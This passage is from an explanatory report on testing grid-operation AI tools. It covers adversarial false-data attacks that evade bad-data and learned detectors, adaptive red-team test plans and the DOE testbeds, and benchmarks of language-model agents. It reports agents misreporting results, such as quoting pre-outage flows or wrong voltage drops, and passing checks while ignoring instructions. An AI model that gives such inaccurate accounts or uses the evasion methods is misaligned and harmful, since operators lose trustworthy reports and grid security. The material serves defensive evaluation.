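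A learned tool that uses the estimated state inherits any errors in that estimate. Adding a learned detector helps only if the detector receives some information that the attack changes, because more training can't make up for missing information. In recordings of real substation traffic, Hoque and colleagues' detectors caught 87 to 98 per cent of attacks that changed the pattern of messages, but only 11 to 35 per cent of those that changed the values inside otherwise ordinary messages.

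Some attacks leave other traces. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, studied three published methods that generate false readings from historical records. The ordinary test caught at most 5 per cent of these attacks on simulated 14-bus and 118-bus grids. The generators reproduced the predictable part of the measurements but not the random meter noise, so the false readings agreed with one another more closely than real readings do. A test that also raises an alarm when J is unusually small caught up to 99 per cent, with a similar rate of false alarms.

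Gradual changes call for a different check. On a simulated 118-bus grid, Hoque and colleagues compared a test for sudden changes with one for grid states unlike those seen in normal operation. They set both tests to a target false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. When the false voltage angle moved by 0.05 degrees per step, the test for unusual states caught every attack. At 0.02 degrees per step, it caught 48 per cent, and the test for sudden changes caught 14 per cent. An operator relying on either test would need to know how much false drift could build up undetected and whether it could hide an overload.

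### A test plan

Engineers should run the following plan on an isolated copy of the tool, with the operator's approval:

1. State the attacker's assumed access. An outsider who can only send inputs and read answers needs a separate test from a supplier's employee with a copy of the model.
2. Measure performance without an attack, on data kept properly apart from training.
3. Measure it again under attacks that use the stated access, and under random changes of the same size.
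4. Translate the loss into overloads, customers disconnected, unnecessary actions or money.
5. Repair the weakness and repeat all the measurements, including the ones without an attack.

Performance without an attack is easy to overstate. Hoque and colleagues trained a detector to sort half-second windows of network traffic and electrical measurements into normal operation and five kinds of attack. They scored it with macro-F1. F1 combines the share of real cases found, R, with the share of alarms that are correct, P:

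F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 averages this over all the classes, and a perfect score is 1. The detector scored 0.96 when the researchers shuffled the windows before dividing them into training and test data, but 0.88 when they trained it on earlier windows and tested it on later ones. Islam and Shihavuddin found a much larger gap in another data set, where neighbouring records were almost identical. Their best model scored 0.905 on shuffled records and 0.594 on files left out of training, while guessing scored about 0.50.

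Two attacks designed for Hoque and colleagues' detector cut its score to 0.67 and 0.34. These scores are a worst-case limit, because the attacks altered the detector's inputs in ways that no real manipulation of a grid could produce. According to *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026), when an attacker changes readings without regard to physics, the changes tend to set off bad-data detection before they are large enough to fool the learned model reliably.

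Checking data against the power flow equations is only a partial defence, however. On two simulated grids, Islam and Shihavuddin's bad-data test flagged every altered case that broke the equations, but only 1.2 and 0.0 per cent of those that satisfied them, the same rates as for unaltered data. Small changes that satisfied the equations, chosen with full knowledge of a neural network, cut its score from at least 0.988 to 0.30. Random changes of the same size that also satisfied the equations left that network and one other model with scores of 0.37 to 0.59. Much of the damage therefore came from sensitivity to noise, which a faulty meter might also expose.

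An operator can't tell from a score what would happen in the control room. Islam and Shihavuddin set their detectors to raise false alarms in about 1 per cent of normal cases, then applied the same attack to all of them. Three detectors flagged 92 to 94 per cent of normal cases. A fourth, a random forest, caught only 1 per cent of the attacks. Staff would notice so many false alarms and could switch to a fallback, but the random forest would appear to be working.

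Consequences also depend on the direction of the error. In the city example, making each line appear to carry 100 MW less than it does hides a failure that could take out both lines and with them half the city's supply. Making each line appear to carry 100 MW more than it does leads the operator to cut imports by 300 MW when 100 MW would be enough, which mostly wastes money. The average error is the same size in both cases, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

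Testers have to check how an attack on a forecasting tool changes the decisions based on its forecasts. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) traces how altered forecast inputs affect plans for restoring supply after an outage. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) looks at electricity price forecasts, which factories use to decide when to run. One attack caused forecast errors two to three times as large as another did. But a factory may move its demand to the hours that are forecast to be cheap, so the attack with the smaller error could still shift more demand to the wrong time.

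A repaired detector needs the same testing as the original. Hoque and colleagues tried training on attacked examples and averaging the detector's answers over randomly altered copies of each input, but both methods restored only part of the lost performance. Islam and Shihavuddin also trained on attacked examples, which raised one model's score under attack by 0.344. But in eight of ten repetitions, the repaired model did little better on ordinary data than a detector that always gives the same answer. It had become hard to fool mainly because it could barely tell inputs apart, and testing it only under attack would have made the repair look successful.

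### Why testers have to adapt

An adaptive tester studies the tool and its defences, then changes the attack to suit them. A standard set of attacks can miss a severe weakness. One of Islam and Shihavuddin's detectors scored 0.56 without an attack and 0.52 under an attack developed against a different model, so it appeared robust. An attack made for the detector itself cut the score to 0.01, meaning the detector was wrong almost every time. In the Grid2Op experiments, changes chosen by a trained program also did far more harm than random faults.

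Comparisons between models can be unfair for the same reason. The most direct attacks calculate how the output responds to a tiny change in each input, which is impossible for decision trees because their output changes in jumps. Islam and Shihavuddin therefore treat the trees' scores under attack as upper limits. If a tree scores better than a neural network, it may be safer, or it may have faced weaker attacks.

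New defences have to pass this kind of test too. Liu and colleagues deliberately left out attackers who know about their check for suspiciously small residuals. The 99 per cent detection rate applies to the three existing methods, and it may be much lower once attackers adapt.

Failing to find an attack is weak evidence that none exists. The rule that 299 clean trials support a failure rate below 1 per cent holds only if the trials resemble the cases that will arise in use, and an attacker looks for exceptions. If one input in a billion causes a dangerous answer, random testing will almost certainly miss it, while a directed search may find it within hours.

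If testers find no successful attack, their report should therefore state their access, methods, hours and number of queries. The buyer can also plant a known weakness in a copy of the tool and see whether the testers find it. If they miss it, their failure to find other weaknesses is poor evidence that none exist. Where practical, a proof that gives a worst-case guarantee over a range of altered inputs is stronger evidence than any number of failed attacks, though it covers only that range. Old test results also lose value as attackers improve. The NSA warns that adversaries already use AI to develop attacks faster, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*.

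### The Mjölnir testbed

Many utilities have no staff who can carry out such tests. In April 2026, the US Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched the Mjölnir AI Testbed for models used in energy operations, planning and grid management. CESER (2026), the department's office for energy cyber security, explains that users upload a model and choose which attacks to run against it. The testbed estimates how likely the model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely, how likely it is to expose sensitive data, and how it performs after a failure or compromise. It is intended for utilities, grid operators, suppliers and research institutions, among others.

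CESER promises "apples-to-apples comparisons" showing which models are most robust and by what margin. Neither its announcement nor FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* gives results for any model. The announcement also doesn't specify the attacks or whether testers tailor them to each model. Without that information, a buyer can't tell whether a high score reflects a strong model or a poorly suited attack. A utility using the testbed should ask for the attack methods along with the score, then work out the consequences on its own grid.

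CESER has since added Stormbreaker, a testbed for language models and agents. *Security of Artificial Intelligence*, from the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), describes an isolated "cyber range" that connects simulated grids to real devices, where researchers can attack AI models safely. Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* describes a project to run attacks at scale and measure the uncertainty in their effects.

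### Limiting what a compromised tool can do

Because tests can't rule out a successful attack, operators also need to limit its effects. The latest joint government guidance on AI in operational technology (systems that monitor and control physical equipment) is *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, from December 2025. The US and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, wrote it with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from five other countries.

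CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that the control network push data out to an AI tool, so that the tool has no permanent connection back in. This suits a day-ahead forecaster, which needs data from the control network but never has to send commands back. To test the arrangement, engineers can assume that an intruder has full control of the forecaster's server and try to reach a breaker from there.

A controller can't be completely isolated because it has to send commands. The guidance advises limiting active control without a person involved, and setting thresholds at which conventional automation takes over. Suppose a tool controls 40 batteries, each of which can switch from charging at 5 MW to discharging at 5 MW. An intruder could change their combined output by 400 MW almost at once. If a separate device limits the total change to 20 MW a minute, the same change takes 20 minutes, long enough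 for staff to notice and disconnect the tool. The limit must run on equipment that the tool's account can't alter. Testers should then look for the most harmful sequence of commands that the limit still permits.

Access limits also make attacks harder to develop. Some of Islam and Shihavuddin's attacks used about 600 queries for each input they altered. If a tool answers only authorised users, limits their requests and records each one, an outsider can't easily make that many attempts unnoticed. These limits don't hinder someone who already has a copy of the model or a good imitation. CISA and ASD's ACSC add that the logs should identify the AI separately from people and other machines, which would let investigators see who or what sent a command.

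Signed updates protect against tampering between the supplier and the operator, because the operator's system checks the signature and refuses any file that has changed. But if an intruder has corrupted the supplier's own training data or software, the supplier will unknowingly sign the bad update. FedScoop mentions a near miss at OpenAI in April 2026, after an attack infected a popular open-source library. An operator should therefore repeat its acceptance tests on every update, install it at one site first and keep the previous version ready.

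Operators can't check components they don't know about. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise them to require a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components, and to ask where its AI models came from and where they run. Suppliers should also disclose how they use the operator's data, whether the product works without a constant internet connection, and any sign that the AI can give improper advice. The operator should be able to switch AI features off. A useful acceptance test is to turn them off during a simulated evening peak and check that the rest of the product still works.

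The guidance is voluntary and sets no pass marks for resistance to attack. A buyer who wants these disclosures, or the right to attack a copy of the product before paying for it, has to put them in the contract.

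## Testing language-model assistants and agents

Engineers can compare a numerical forecast with what happened, but a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, writes text. Two correct reports on the same outage may have almost no sentences in common, and an incorrect report can be better written than both. To find out whether a report is right, engineers have to check which study the software ran, which version of the grid it used, and what it did with the results.

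### From a question to a simulation

Grid staff can use a language model to find the rule that covers a situation, draft a log or report, run simulation software or propose an action. *Grid-Orch* (Liu, Dong and Lian, 2026) describes a system for local distribution grids. An engineer might ask it whether any part of a neighbourhood grid has a voltage problem. The model chooses from 36 tools, each performing one operation, such as solving a power flow or listing voltages. It writes a command, the simulator runs it and returns the result, and the model chooses another tool or writes its answer. Screening a new solar or battery connection this way takes less than two minutes, instead of the hours needed to write scripts. Developers call a model working in such a loop an agent, a term they also use for the reinforcement-learning programs tested on Grid2Op.

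Trashchenkov (2026), in *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, warns that a second language model grading the reports gives high scores to fluent explanations even when the decisions behind them are unsound. For example, an agent can write a convincing justification for a relay setting that would disconnect the wrong equipment. Trashchenkov leaves the explanation out of the score and uses a program to recalculate the engineering result.

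### Five checks on every answer

| Question | Test | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent understand the request? | Compare its plan with an engineer's, for several wordings of the same request | Whether it carries out the plan |
| Did it call the right tool with the right inputs? | Replay the logged commands and compare the resulting grid model with the required one | Whether the calculation works |
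| Did the calculation converge? | Read the solver's status and check the power balance at every bus | Whether the report describes the result correctly |
| Does the summary match the numbers? | Recompute each statement, including which element and grid state it refers to | Whether the agent filled a gap with a guess |
| Did it stop when information was missing? | Remove a value it needs and see whether it asks | Whether it also stops when nothing is missing |

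Requests are often ambiguous. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* uses the example "perform a N-1 contingency analysis to evaluate the impact of disconnecting line 171". An agent could remove line 171 and check the limits once, or it could treat line 171 as already out of service and test the loss of each remaining element. If the engineer wanted the second study and the agent ran the first, it might correctly report no overloads even though the next failure would cause one. A good agent would ask which study the engineer wants, or at least say in the report how it interpreted the request.

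Wrong inputs are easy to miss because the simulator accepts them. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems*, Tsybina, Konjicija and Peles (2026) asked agents to find every bus that could host a new load of 100 MW and 10 megavars of reactive power. An agent using DeepSeek V4 Pro left out the reactive power in 5 of 10 attempts. It then identified the mistake and tried again, but the surrounding software treated the corrected request as a repeat and returned the old results. Replaying the commands would expose both the language model's omission and the software's error.

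A calculation that fails to converge can still output numbers that look like results. In dynamic studies, a simulation that runs to the end doesn't show that the grid is stable. In *AgentiGrid*, Tsybina, Brunhoeber and colleagues (2026) therefore first simulated 15 seconds without a fault to check that the starting state held steady. They also compared the agent with a person using the same simulator, since two simulators can disagree for reasons unrelated to the agent.

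Testing whether an agent declines to answer when it should requires questions that its documents don't answer. *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment* (Huang, Kapoor and Louise, 2026) describes a test of a document-search agent on 100 questions about company reports. The reports didn't contain answers to 51 of the questions, and the agent correctly declined 45 of those. At a similar rate, an agent searching an operator's own procedures would invent a rule for about one in nine of the questions that the procedures don't cover. Testers also need answerable questions, because an agent that declined everything would score perfectly on the unanswerable ones.

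When an assistant searches procedures to answer questions, testers should score its citations as well as its answers. Huang and colleagues tested their agent and a general coding agent on 45 questions about British grid regulation. Both answered every question correctly, but Huang and colleagues' agent cited 97 per cent of the correct evidence and the coding agent cited 86 per cent. Staff would have to find the missing passages themselves before relying on the answer.

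### A right calculation with a wrong conclusion

In the example of the city that imports 1,100 MW over two lines, each with a limit of 1,000 MW, an engineer asks an agent whether the grid would stay within its limits if line A failed. The agent loads the evening's grid model, removes line A and runs a power flow. The solver converges with 1,100 MW on line B, 10 per cent above its limit.

The agent then writes: "After the loss of line A, line B carries 550 MW, 55 per cent of its limit. The grid has N-1 security." But 550 MW is line B's flow before the outage. The agent understood the request, called the right tool with the right inputs and got a converged result, so it would pass any test that checks only tool calls. An operator who trusts the agent may read only its conclusion and leave the gas turbine off.

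A common safeguard checks whether every number in the report appears in the agent's log. It wouldn't help here because the log contains 550 MW as the flow on line B in the intact grid.

Tsybina, Brunhoeber and colleagues found the same kind of error in a real test. Their agent added a large load to one bus of a 10,000-bus grid, which lowered the voltage there from 1.096 to 0.937 times its nominal value, a drop of 0.159. In two sessions, the model GLM-5.3 instead used a starting voltage of 0.963, which was the lowest on the grid and belonged to a different bus. It therefore reported a drop of 0.026, about a sixth of the true figure, and the number-tracing check did not catch the error in either session.

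A stricter check would attach four labels to each number: the element, the grid state, the quantity and the unit. The agent would have to submit "line B, line A out, active power, MW" with its figure, and a program would look up that entry and find 1,100. The program could also compare the figure with the limit and report whether it is within the limit, leaving the language model to explain the result. Units also need checking, since Trashchenkov found one agent reporting a fault current a thousand times too small. Liu and colleagues attach units to every tool result to prevent such mistakes.

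### Scores from the 2026 benchmarks

*ProOPF* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could turn written requests into working code for optimal power flow. Six models attempted the benchmark's 121 tasks after seeing worked examples.

| Request | Tasks | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Change stated values | 36 | 94% |
| Change stated values and the structure of the problem | 29 | 38% |
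| Infer which values change, for example from a heatwave warning | 30 | 7% |
| Infer the values and change the structure | 26 | 0% |

The models could follow "increase the load at bus 7 by 10 per cent" but rarely worked out that a heatwave lowers the safe loading of lines. Giving GPT-5.2 sample code and written guidance on what such conditions mean for the grid raised its score from 7 to 27 per cent on the third kind of task and from 0 to 27 per cent on the fourth. An operator could therefore gain a lot by writing down what its staff mean by "heavy load" or "storm conditions".

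*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) had agents search for the most severe double outages on a 39-bus grid. The grid has 46 lines and transformers that can fail, which makes 1,035 possible double outages. The agent could run a full check on only 80 of them and had to submit the 20 most severe. A hidden program had already ranked all 1,035. Each agent worked through eight versions of the grid with different loads and generation.

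| Method | Share of the 20 worst outages found | Share found and submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule: check pairs of heavily loaded lines first | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% | 30% |
| Command-R | 13% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% | 8% |
| Random choice | 8% | 8% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1% | 1% |

The best language model did worse than a rule that an engineer could write in an afternoon, and its results varied far more between versions of the grid. Command-R found some severe outages but submitted a final report for only one version in eight, so nearly all of its useful work was lost. A test that counted only successful tool calls would not have detected the missing reports.

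Mylonas and colleagues also define a false-safe rate, the share of dangerous cases missing from the submitted and checked list. The test counted 52 outages as dangerous but let an agent submit only 20, so even a perfect agent would have a false-safe rate of 62 per cent. A buyer should require a list long enough to hold every dangerous case. The test also used the DC approximation, so it did not assess voltage. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (2026) proposes companion tests for dynamic studies.

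### The connection-assessment study of November 2026

Before a new power station or data centre connects, engineers have to study its effect on the grid. Huang and colleagues built Grid Studio, an agent for this work, and tested it on 519 tasks from eight published benchmark families, with networks of 4 to 9,241 buses. They gave half the score for a correct answer backed by verified work, a quarter for a correct answer and a quarter for how close the answer was, so a correct answer without verified work earned 50 per cent.

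| System | Score | Median time per task | Passed on networks above 2,000 buses (109 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid Studio | 99.9% | 14 seconds | 108 |
| Power-Agent | 99.4% | 17 seconds | 106 |
| Codex CLI with GPT-6.1 sol | 99.4% | 22 seconds | 90 |
| Claude Code | 85.4% | 22 seconds | 74 |
| GPT-6.1 sol without tools | 40.8% | 58 seconds | 0 |
| Fable 5.1 without tools | 28.3% | 163 seconds | 0 |

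Agents with tools have become good at single, well-specified studies. Huang and colleagues' tests included 18 tasks from PFBench, each of which specifies load changes and requires a result from the new power flow. The top three systems scored 100 per cent on those and on 19 tasks from ProOPF. The ProOPF result can't be compared directly with the scores Shen and colleagues reported, because Huang and colleagues used only 19 of the 121 tasks and supplied missing details in six of them.

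They also supplied missing details in 156 of the 352 tasks from another family, PowerCodeBench. This made the comparison between systems fairer, but it meant the tests could not show whether an agent would notice missing details and ask for them, even though nobody fills in an engineer's request beforehand in real use.

The headline score also averages the eight families equally, so seven tasks about switching count as much as the 352 from PowerCodeBench. Across all 519 tasks, Codex CLI missed 23, or 4.4 per cent, and Grid Studio missed three. Huang and colleagues developed Grid Studio themselves. They extended its tools when a benchmark required a study it couldn't yet run, then repeated the affected tests. Its score therefore reflects tasks its developers had already seen, and a utility's own requests would be a harder test.

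Even verified work can lead to a poor engineering decision. In a separate test, Grid Studio chose grid reinforcements for each of five new connections, twice using only its own judgement and twice with an optimiser. Both sets of plans cleared every overload that the projects caused, so checking limits alone would have passed them all. But for a 700 MW project on a 118-bus grid, the agent's own plans cost $395 million on average, compared with $166 million for the optimised ones.

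An agent can also reach the correct answer through wrong work. ProOPF accepts an answer if the total cost matches the reference. Suppose a request raises a generator's limit from 140 to 200 MW, but the cheapest plan uses only 120 MW from it. An agent that ignores the instruction gets the same cost and passes, but its model would give the wrong plan on a hotter day. Huang and colleagues replay Grid Studio's commands to catch such omissions. For agents that write their own code, the researchers check the reported solutions, but this check missed two such omissions in a trial.

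### Stormbreaker: one change at a time, then harder cases

An agent's score depends on its instructions, tools and surrounding software as well as its language model, so a buyer can't predict it from the model's name alone. Trashchenkov ran GLM-4.6 on 41 tasks inside two programs, and it scored 0.78 in OpenCode and 0.44 in Aider.

The U.S. government's Stormbreaker testbed is designed to separate these effects. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two methods. In configuration transfer, testers change one or more parts of the system, such as the prompt, a tool or the simulated environment, and measure the effect in a controlled experiment. In limit discovery, they keep making a scenario harder until the system fails.

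The November study illustrates why testers should change one part at a time. Power-Agent adds ready-made grid tools, written playbooks and a library for power flow calculations to Claude Code. Together they raised Claude Code's score from 85.4 to 99.4 per cent. But the agent called the ready-made tools on only 46 of the 519 tasks, so most of the gain must have come from the playbooks or the library. Testers would have to add those two separately to find out which.

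Changing one part at a time can miss faults that appear only in combination, such as when a new model responds incorrectly to an old prompt. With five parts and three options for each, this method takes 11 configurations, while testing every combination takes 243. A utility can reasonably start with the 11, then test the exact combination it plans to use.

The July study by Tsybina, Konjicija and Peles provides six levels of increasingly difficult tasks that testers can use to find an agent's limits. The study's agents could find places for a new load and check reactive power on grids of up to 1,000 buses. They failed from the third level up, where they had to test all the contingencies near a new load. One agent spent its time working out what counted as a contingency and never sent one to the solver. On 10,000 buses, the agents failed even the easiest tasks, partly because ordinary code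 copied the whole network for every candidate bus. Changing the language model wouldn't have fixed that, so testers should record which part of the system failed as well as the limit they found.

The department's announcement gives no scores. It presents Stormbreaker as a way to study both defensive uses of AI and its use by attackers.

### Repeated runs, silent updates and leaked questions

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so the same request can produce different commands on different runs. Some suppliers let customers turn the randomness down, but GPT-6 Luna, one of the models in the AgentiGrid study, accepts only one setting. If the runs are independent, an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time has only a 35 per cent chance of ten correct runs in a row. Results also depend on whether a supplier counts at least one success in several attempts or requires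 every attempt to succeed. The DeepSeek agent that left out the reactive power was right half the time, so it would have a 99.9 per cent chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, but a 0.1 per cent chance of ten successes. Control-room operators need the second figure because they do not know which attempts are correct.

AgentiGrid's agents issued the right commands in all 120 sessions, in which four models each ran three experiments ten times. This is a strong result for those experiments, but ten runs without a failure support only a failure rate below 26 per cent for any one model and experiment. The prompts also named the bus, the fault, its timing and the voltage limits, so the test provides little evidence about how the agents would handle vaguer requests.

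The wording of a request adds further variation. In *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation*, Chen, Huang and Sun (2026) had language models solve 50 small power flow cases themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error was 0.257 MW or megavars with a plain description and 0.789 with the same kind of information in a structured format. Testers should therefore vary the wording as well as repeat each request. For common studies, Liu and colleagues reduce the variation by having the language model choose the study and ordinary code carry out its steps in the same order every time.

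A supplier that hosts a model can replace it under the same name, and the operator may notice only when the answers change. Trashchenkov calls the June results a snapshot because both the models and the programs around them change frequently. The operator should log the exact version of each model and program and regularly rerun a fixed set of its own cases, including some that the agent should decline. If an update makes the agent fail one case in 20, a set of 60 cases will reveal at least one failure about 95 per cent of the time. An operator that runs the model on its own computers, which Grid-Orch allows, can decide when the model changes.

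A language model may also score well because it has memorised the answers. Most benchmarks use the same few standard grids, whose voltages and costs were published years ago, so the questions and answers may be in its training data. Trashchenkov publishes the program that generates new cases but keeps its random seed secret. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 0.973 on the public cases and 0.995 on fresh ones, which showed no sign of memorisation. An operator can do something similar by changing the loads on its own grid model and solving the new cases with conventional software.

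Fresh cases can expose mistakes in the test itself. In one of Trashchenkov's cases, three agents all located a fault in the same section of line, and the scoring program wrongly marked all three incorrect. The program's model of fault indicators contained an error, and the reference solution had the same error because both used the same code. When every agent gives the same "wrong" answer, an engineer should work the case by hand before concluding that the agents made a mistake.

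### Untested steps before operational use

The French operator RTE has tried its agent on standard test grids and on its own full-size models. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* reports that the agent could load a network, create contingencies and retrieve the results of an N-1 study. RTE has not yet measured how often the agent succeeds. It plans to test the simulation tools without a language model, then the agent's complete studies, and finally how useful and controllable staff find the agent.

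Long studies need the most work. If an engineer changes the grid in the second step and compares remedies in the tenth, the agent must still be using the changed grid. It also has to recover when a calculation fails halfway. On a large grid, the results are too long for the language model to read at once, so RTE's software filters and condenses them first. Testers should plant a known overload in the results and check that it is still there afterward, because the agent can't report an overload that the software has removed. RTE also wants to restrict tools by user role and require a person's approval for critical actions, and both controls need separate tests.

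Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, is working with Amazon Web Services on a different weakness, which is that language models produce text from probabilities and can make errors when answering questions (PNNL, 2026). The two organizations plan to evaluate neuro-symbolic AI, which combines learned pattern recognition with explicit knowledge, in this case the physics of the grid. They will test it in PNNL's Electricity Infrastructure Operations Center, which has two control rooms built to mirror real grid operations. The test scenarios will include wildfires, hurricanes and attacks. The partners have not yet published results.

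In the city example, a language model might propose connecting the weak third line. A check based on physical rules could calculate that this line would overload after a failure, and block the proposal. But the check would accept a correctly calculated study of the wrong line, because that study breaks no physical rule. Testers would still have to compare the study with what the engineer asked for.

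## Moving a tool into live operation and checking it there

A tool can pass every test on past data, in simulation and under attack without having worked alongside busy staff, with late readings, on a grid that responds to its actions. Operators can limit the risk by giving the tool authority in stages and deciding in advance what would return it to an earlier stage.

### Five stages and a way back from each

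| Stage | What the tool does | Evidence needed to advance | Event that sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Runs on recorded days, with data arriving in the original order | It meets every acceptance criterion, including those for extreme days | It fails a criterion, or needs data that would have arrived too late |
| Shadow operation | Runs on live data and writes its output to a log | It has met its deadlines through a peak season, and engineers have explained each large disagreement with the present method | Its live results are clearly worse than in replay |
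| Advice to selected staff | Shows its output to a few trained people | They make better decisions with it and catch enough deliberately planted errors | They approve a dangerous planted error |
| Limited authority | Acts alone in one area, or up to a fixed size | The grid responds as predicted, and the fallback has taken over successfully in a live drill | It breaks a limit, causes an oscillation or fails to hand over |
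| Wider use | Acts throughout its tested range | Regular reviews confirm the earlier results | A drift alarm, a serious incident or a major change to the grid |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar path for learned controllers, reserving full deployment for tools after engineers have tested their monitoring and rollback (restoring the previous version). A forecast that only informs people can skip the limited-authority stage and go from a few trained users to the whole control room.

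The events in the last column need numerical thresholds before the stage begins, because a team that has spent two years on a tool will otherwise be tempted to treat each bad day as an exception. The length of a stage matters less than the conditions that occur during it. A month of shadow operation in spring provides 720 hours of data but doesn't show how the tool performs in a heatwave.

### Where operators stood in 2024

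*A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (Cremer, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of about 110 experts who use or develop machine learning for grid operation. Just over half worked for system operators or utilities, and the rest were academics and vendors.

| Use | Already in use | Medium or high priority | Low priority or not relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
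| Forecasting demand and local generation | 48% | 48% | 4% |
| Risk assessment | 9% | 65% | 26% |
| Grid monitoring | 8% | 65% | 27% |
| Simulation | 7% | 57% | 36% |
| Market management | 7% | 57% | 36% |
| Operations processes | 6% | 60% | 34% |
| Help with reporting | 6% | 49% | 45% |
| Unplanned emergencies | 5% | 60% | 35% |

These are shares of respondents, so 48 per cent isn't the share of grids with a learned forecast. Forecasting still leads the other uses by a wide margin, probably because its errors are visible within a day and a person can ignore a bad forecast.

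Half of the respondents described scattered interest from several departments, with isolated prototypes and no common plan. About 40 per cent had difficulty connecting new tools to older systems, and 65 per cent named poor data or missing links between data sources as a barrier. Many tools therefore stall for reasons unrelated to model quality.

Cremer and colleagues propose a roadmap based on technology readiness levels, which run from 1 (a basic principle) to 9 (a system proven in use). Research centres take an idea through levels 1 and 2, a vendor or consortium builds a working prototype at levels 3 to 5, and testing with operators covers levels 6 to 9. The roadmap includes "switchbacks", which return a tool to an earlier level. After a review, a tool might go from level 7 back to level 4 because the operator's computers differ from the developer's. A tool retrained in response to users'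 feedback can go from level 9 back to level 7, where engineers test it again. Cremer and colleagues discourage plans that routinely send a finished product back to level 4 or 2, because this slows development.

### A solar forecast reaches the British control room

Since the survey, Britain's grid operator, the National Energy System Operator (NESO), has put a machine-learning solar forecast into routine use. NESO, known as National Grid ESO until October 2024, started the project in September 2021 with the non-profit developer Open Climate Fix. The system, Quartz Solar, combines satellite images of clouds with weather forecasts and measurements of solar output.

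NESO's *Solar PV Nowcasting* (2026) describes each step. The developers trained the first models on data from 2020 and tested them on data from 2021. For forecasts up to two hours ahead, the average error was 233 MW, compared with 650 MW for NESO's existing method. The developers showed NESO stakeholders a prototype display in June 2022. The forecast was later displayed on a large screen in the control room for more than two years, and engineers consulted it daily. This was the advice stage rather than shadow operation, because the engineers could act on the forecast.

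Quartz's forecast was wrong by 1,000 MW on 5 per cent of days, compared with 23 per cent for the operator's own forecast. Open Climate Fix's *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* (2025) calls the system 2.8 times as accurate as earlier tools, which matches the comparison with NESO's 2021 method. In a later comparison, Quartz's errors were 38 per cent lower than those of the operator's own forecast, making it about 1.6 times as accurate. The two comparisons may cover different lead times. An operator deciding whether to advance a tool should compare it with the method staff use at the time, since that method may also have improved.

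Running the service revealed faults unrelated to average accuracy. Small pieces of code broke in a leap year, which testing on 2021 data could not have caught because that year had no 29 February. Results also differed between a local computer using several processors and a cloud computer using one. The developers kept separate development and production systems so that experiments could not disturb the live forecast. NESO reports the service was available more than 99.5 per cent of the time, which could still leave the control room without it for up to 44 hours a year.

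### A dispatch tool goes back after three days

NESO had a rougher start with its Open Balancing Platform, which sends instructions to batteries and small power stations. On 12 December 2023 it introduced "bulk dispatch", in which an optimiser proposes a set of sites and an engineer can then send hundreds of instructions by pressing one button (National Grid ESO, 2023). NESO described the platform as using artificial intelligence, but its release notes describe an optimiser and don't mention a learned model. The case is therefore more relevant to introducing a dispatch tool than to machine learning.

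Before the launch, staff said in National Grid ESO's *Dispatch Transparency Event Q&A* that they had compared new dispatch tools with existing algorithms on a number of past days and planned to run the tools in shadow mode for a longer comparison. Shortly before the launch, NESO reported successful tests for batteries and small power stations.

In live use, the platform four times issued high-cost instructions to batteries without correctly flagging them to staff. NESO classed one as a "Manifest Error". Some prices reached £99,000 per megawatt-hour (Holness-Mckenzie, 2024, *Balancing Mechanism*). On 15 December the control room returned to its older systems for batteries while the new platform kept running, according to market analysts at Modo Energy. NESO released a fix on 8 January and resumed bulk dispatch for batteries the same day.

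The first fix did not remove every cause of wrong prices. NESO's *Balancing Programme Webinar* (2024), from March, lists three causes. The January fix dealt with batteries that changed output quickly near the end of a trading period. In February, NESO fixed a fault that arose when a site's declared limits overlapped with an earlier instruction. NESO found the third fault in testing, before it affected live operation.

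An engineer who sends hundreds of instructions at once can't check every price. A fixed rule could have held back any instruction above, say, £1,000 per megawatt-hour until someone approved it separately. That would have stopped the £99,000 instructions whatever caused them.

NESO also used live measurements to find less dramatic faults. National Grid ESO's *Balancing Programme Webinar* (September 2024) tracks the share of instructions that ended up void after each release. For small power stations, it rose from 11.7 per cent in mid-March to 14.2 per cent later that month, then fell to 1.6 per cent by August. For batteries, it fell from 6.1 to 0.2 per cent over the same five months. The measurements lasted between eight hours and seven days, so small differences between releases may be due to chance, but the overall fall is clear.

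### What happens when nobody acts on the tool's output

Shadow operation can reveal faults that earlier tests miss, because live data arrive late, out of order and in combinations that nobody thought to simulate. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports an example from robot software. In each repetition of its experiment, shadow operation exposed 17 updates that departed from policy and 8 that retried failed actions erratically, all of which isolated tests had missed.

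Running a tool in parallel with the existing method works best when the tool's output has little effect on the result used to score it. NESO's learned reserve-setting tool is a good candidate. If the tool would have held 2,800 MW for forecast errors and the actual shortfall was 3,000 MW, engineers can see that it would have been 200 MW short, even though the control room held a different amount. NESO's *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve Setting* (2021) set two points at which the project could stop, a check for insurmountable data problems and then a comparison with the existing method. The project also planned to run both methods in parallel.

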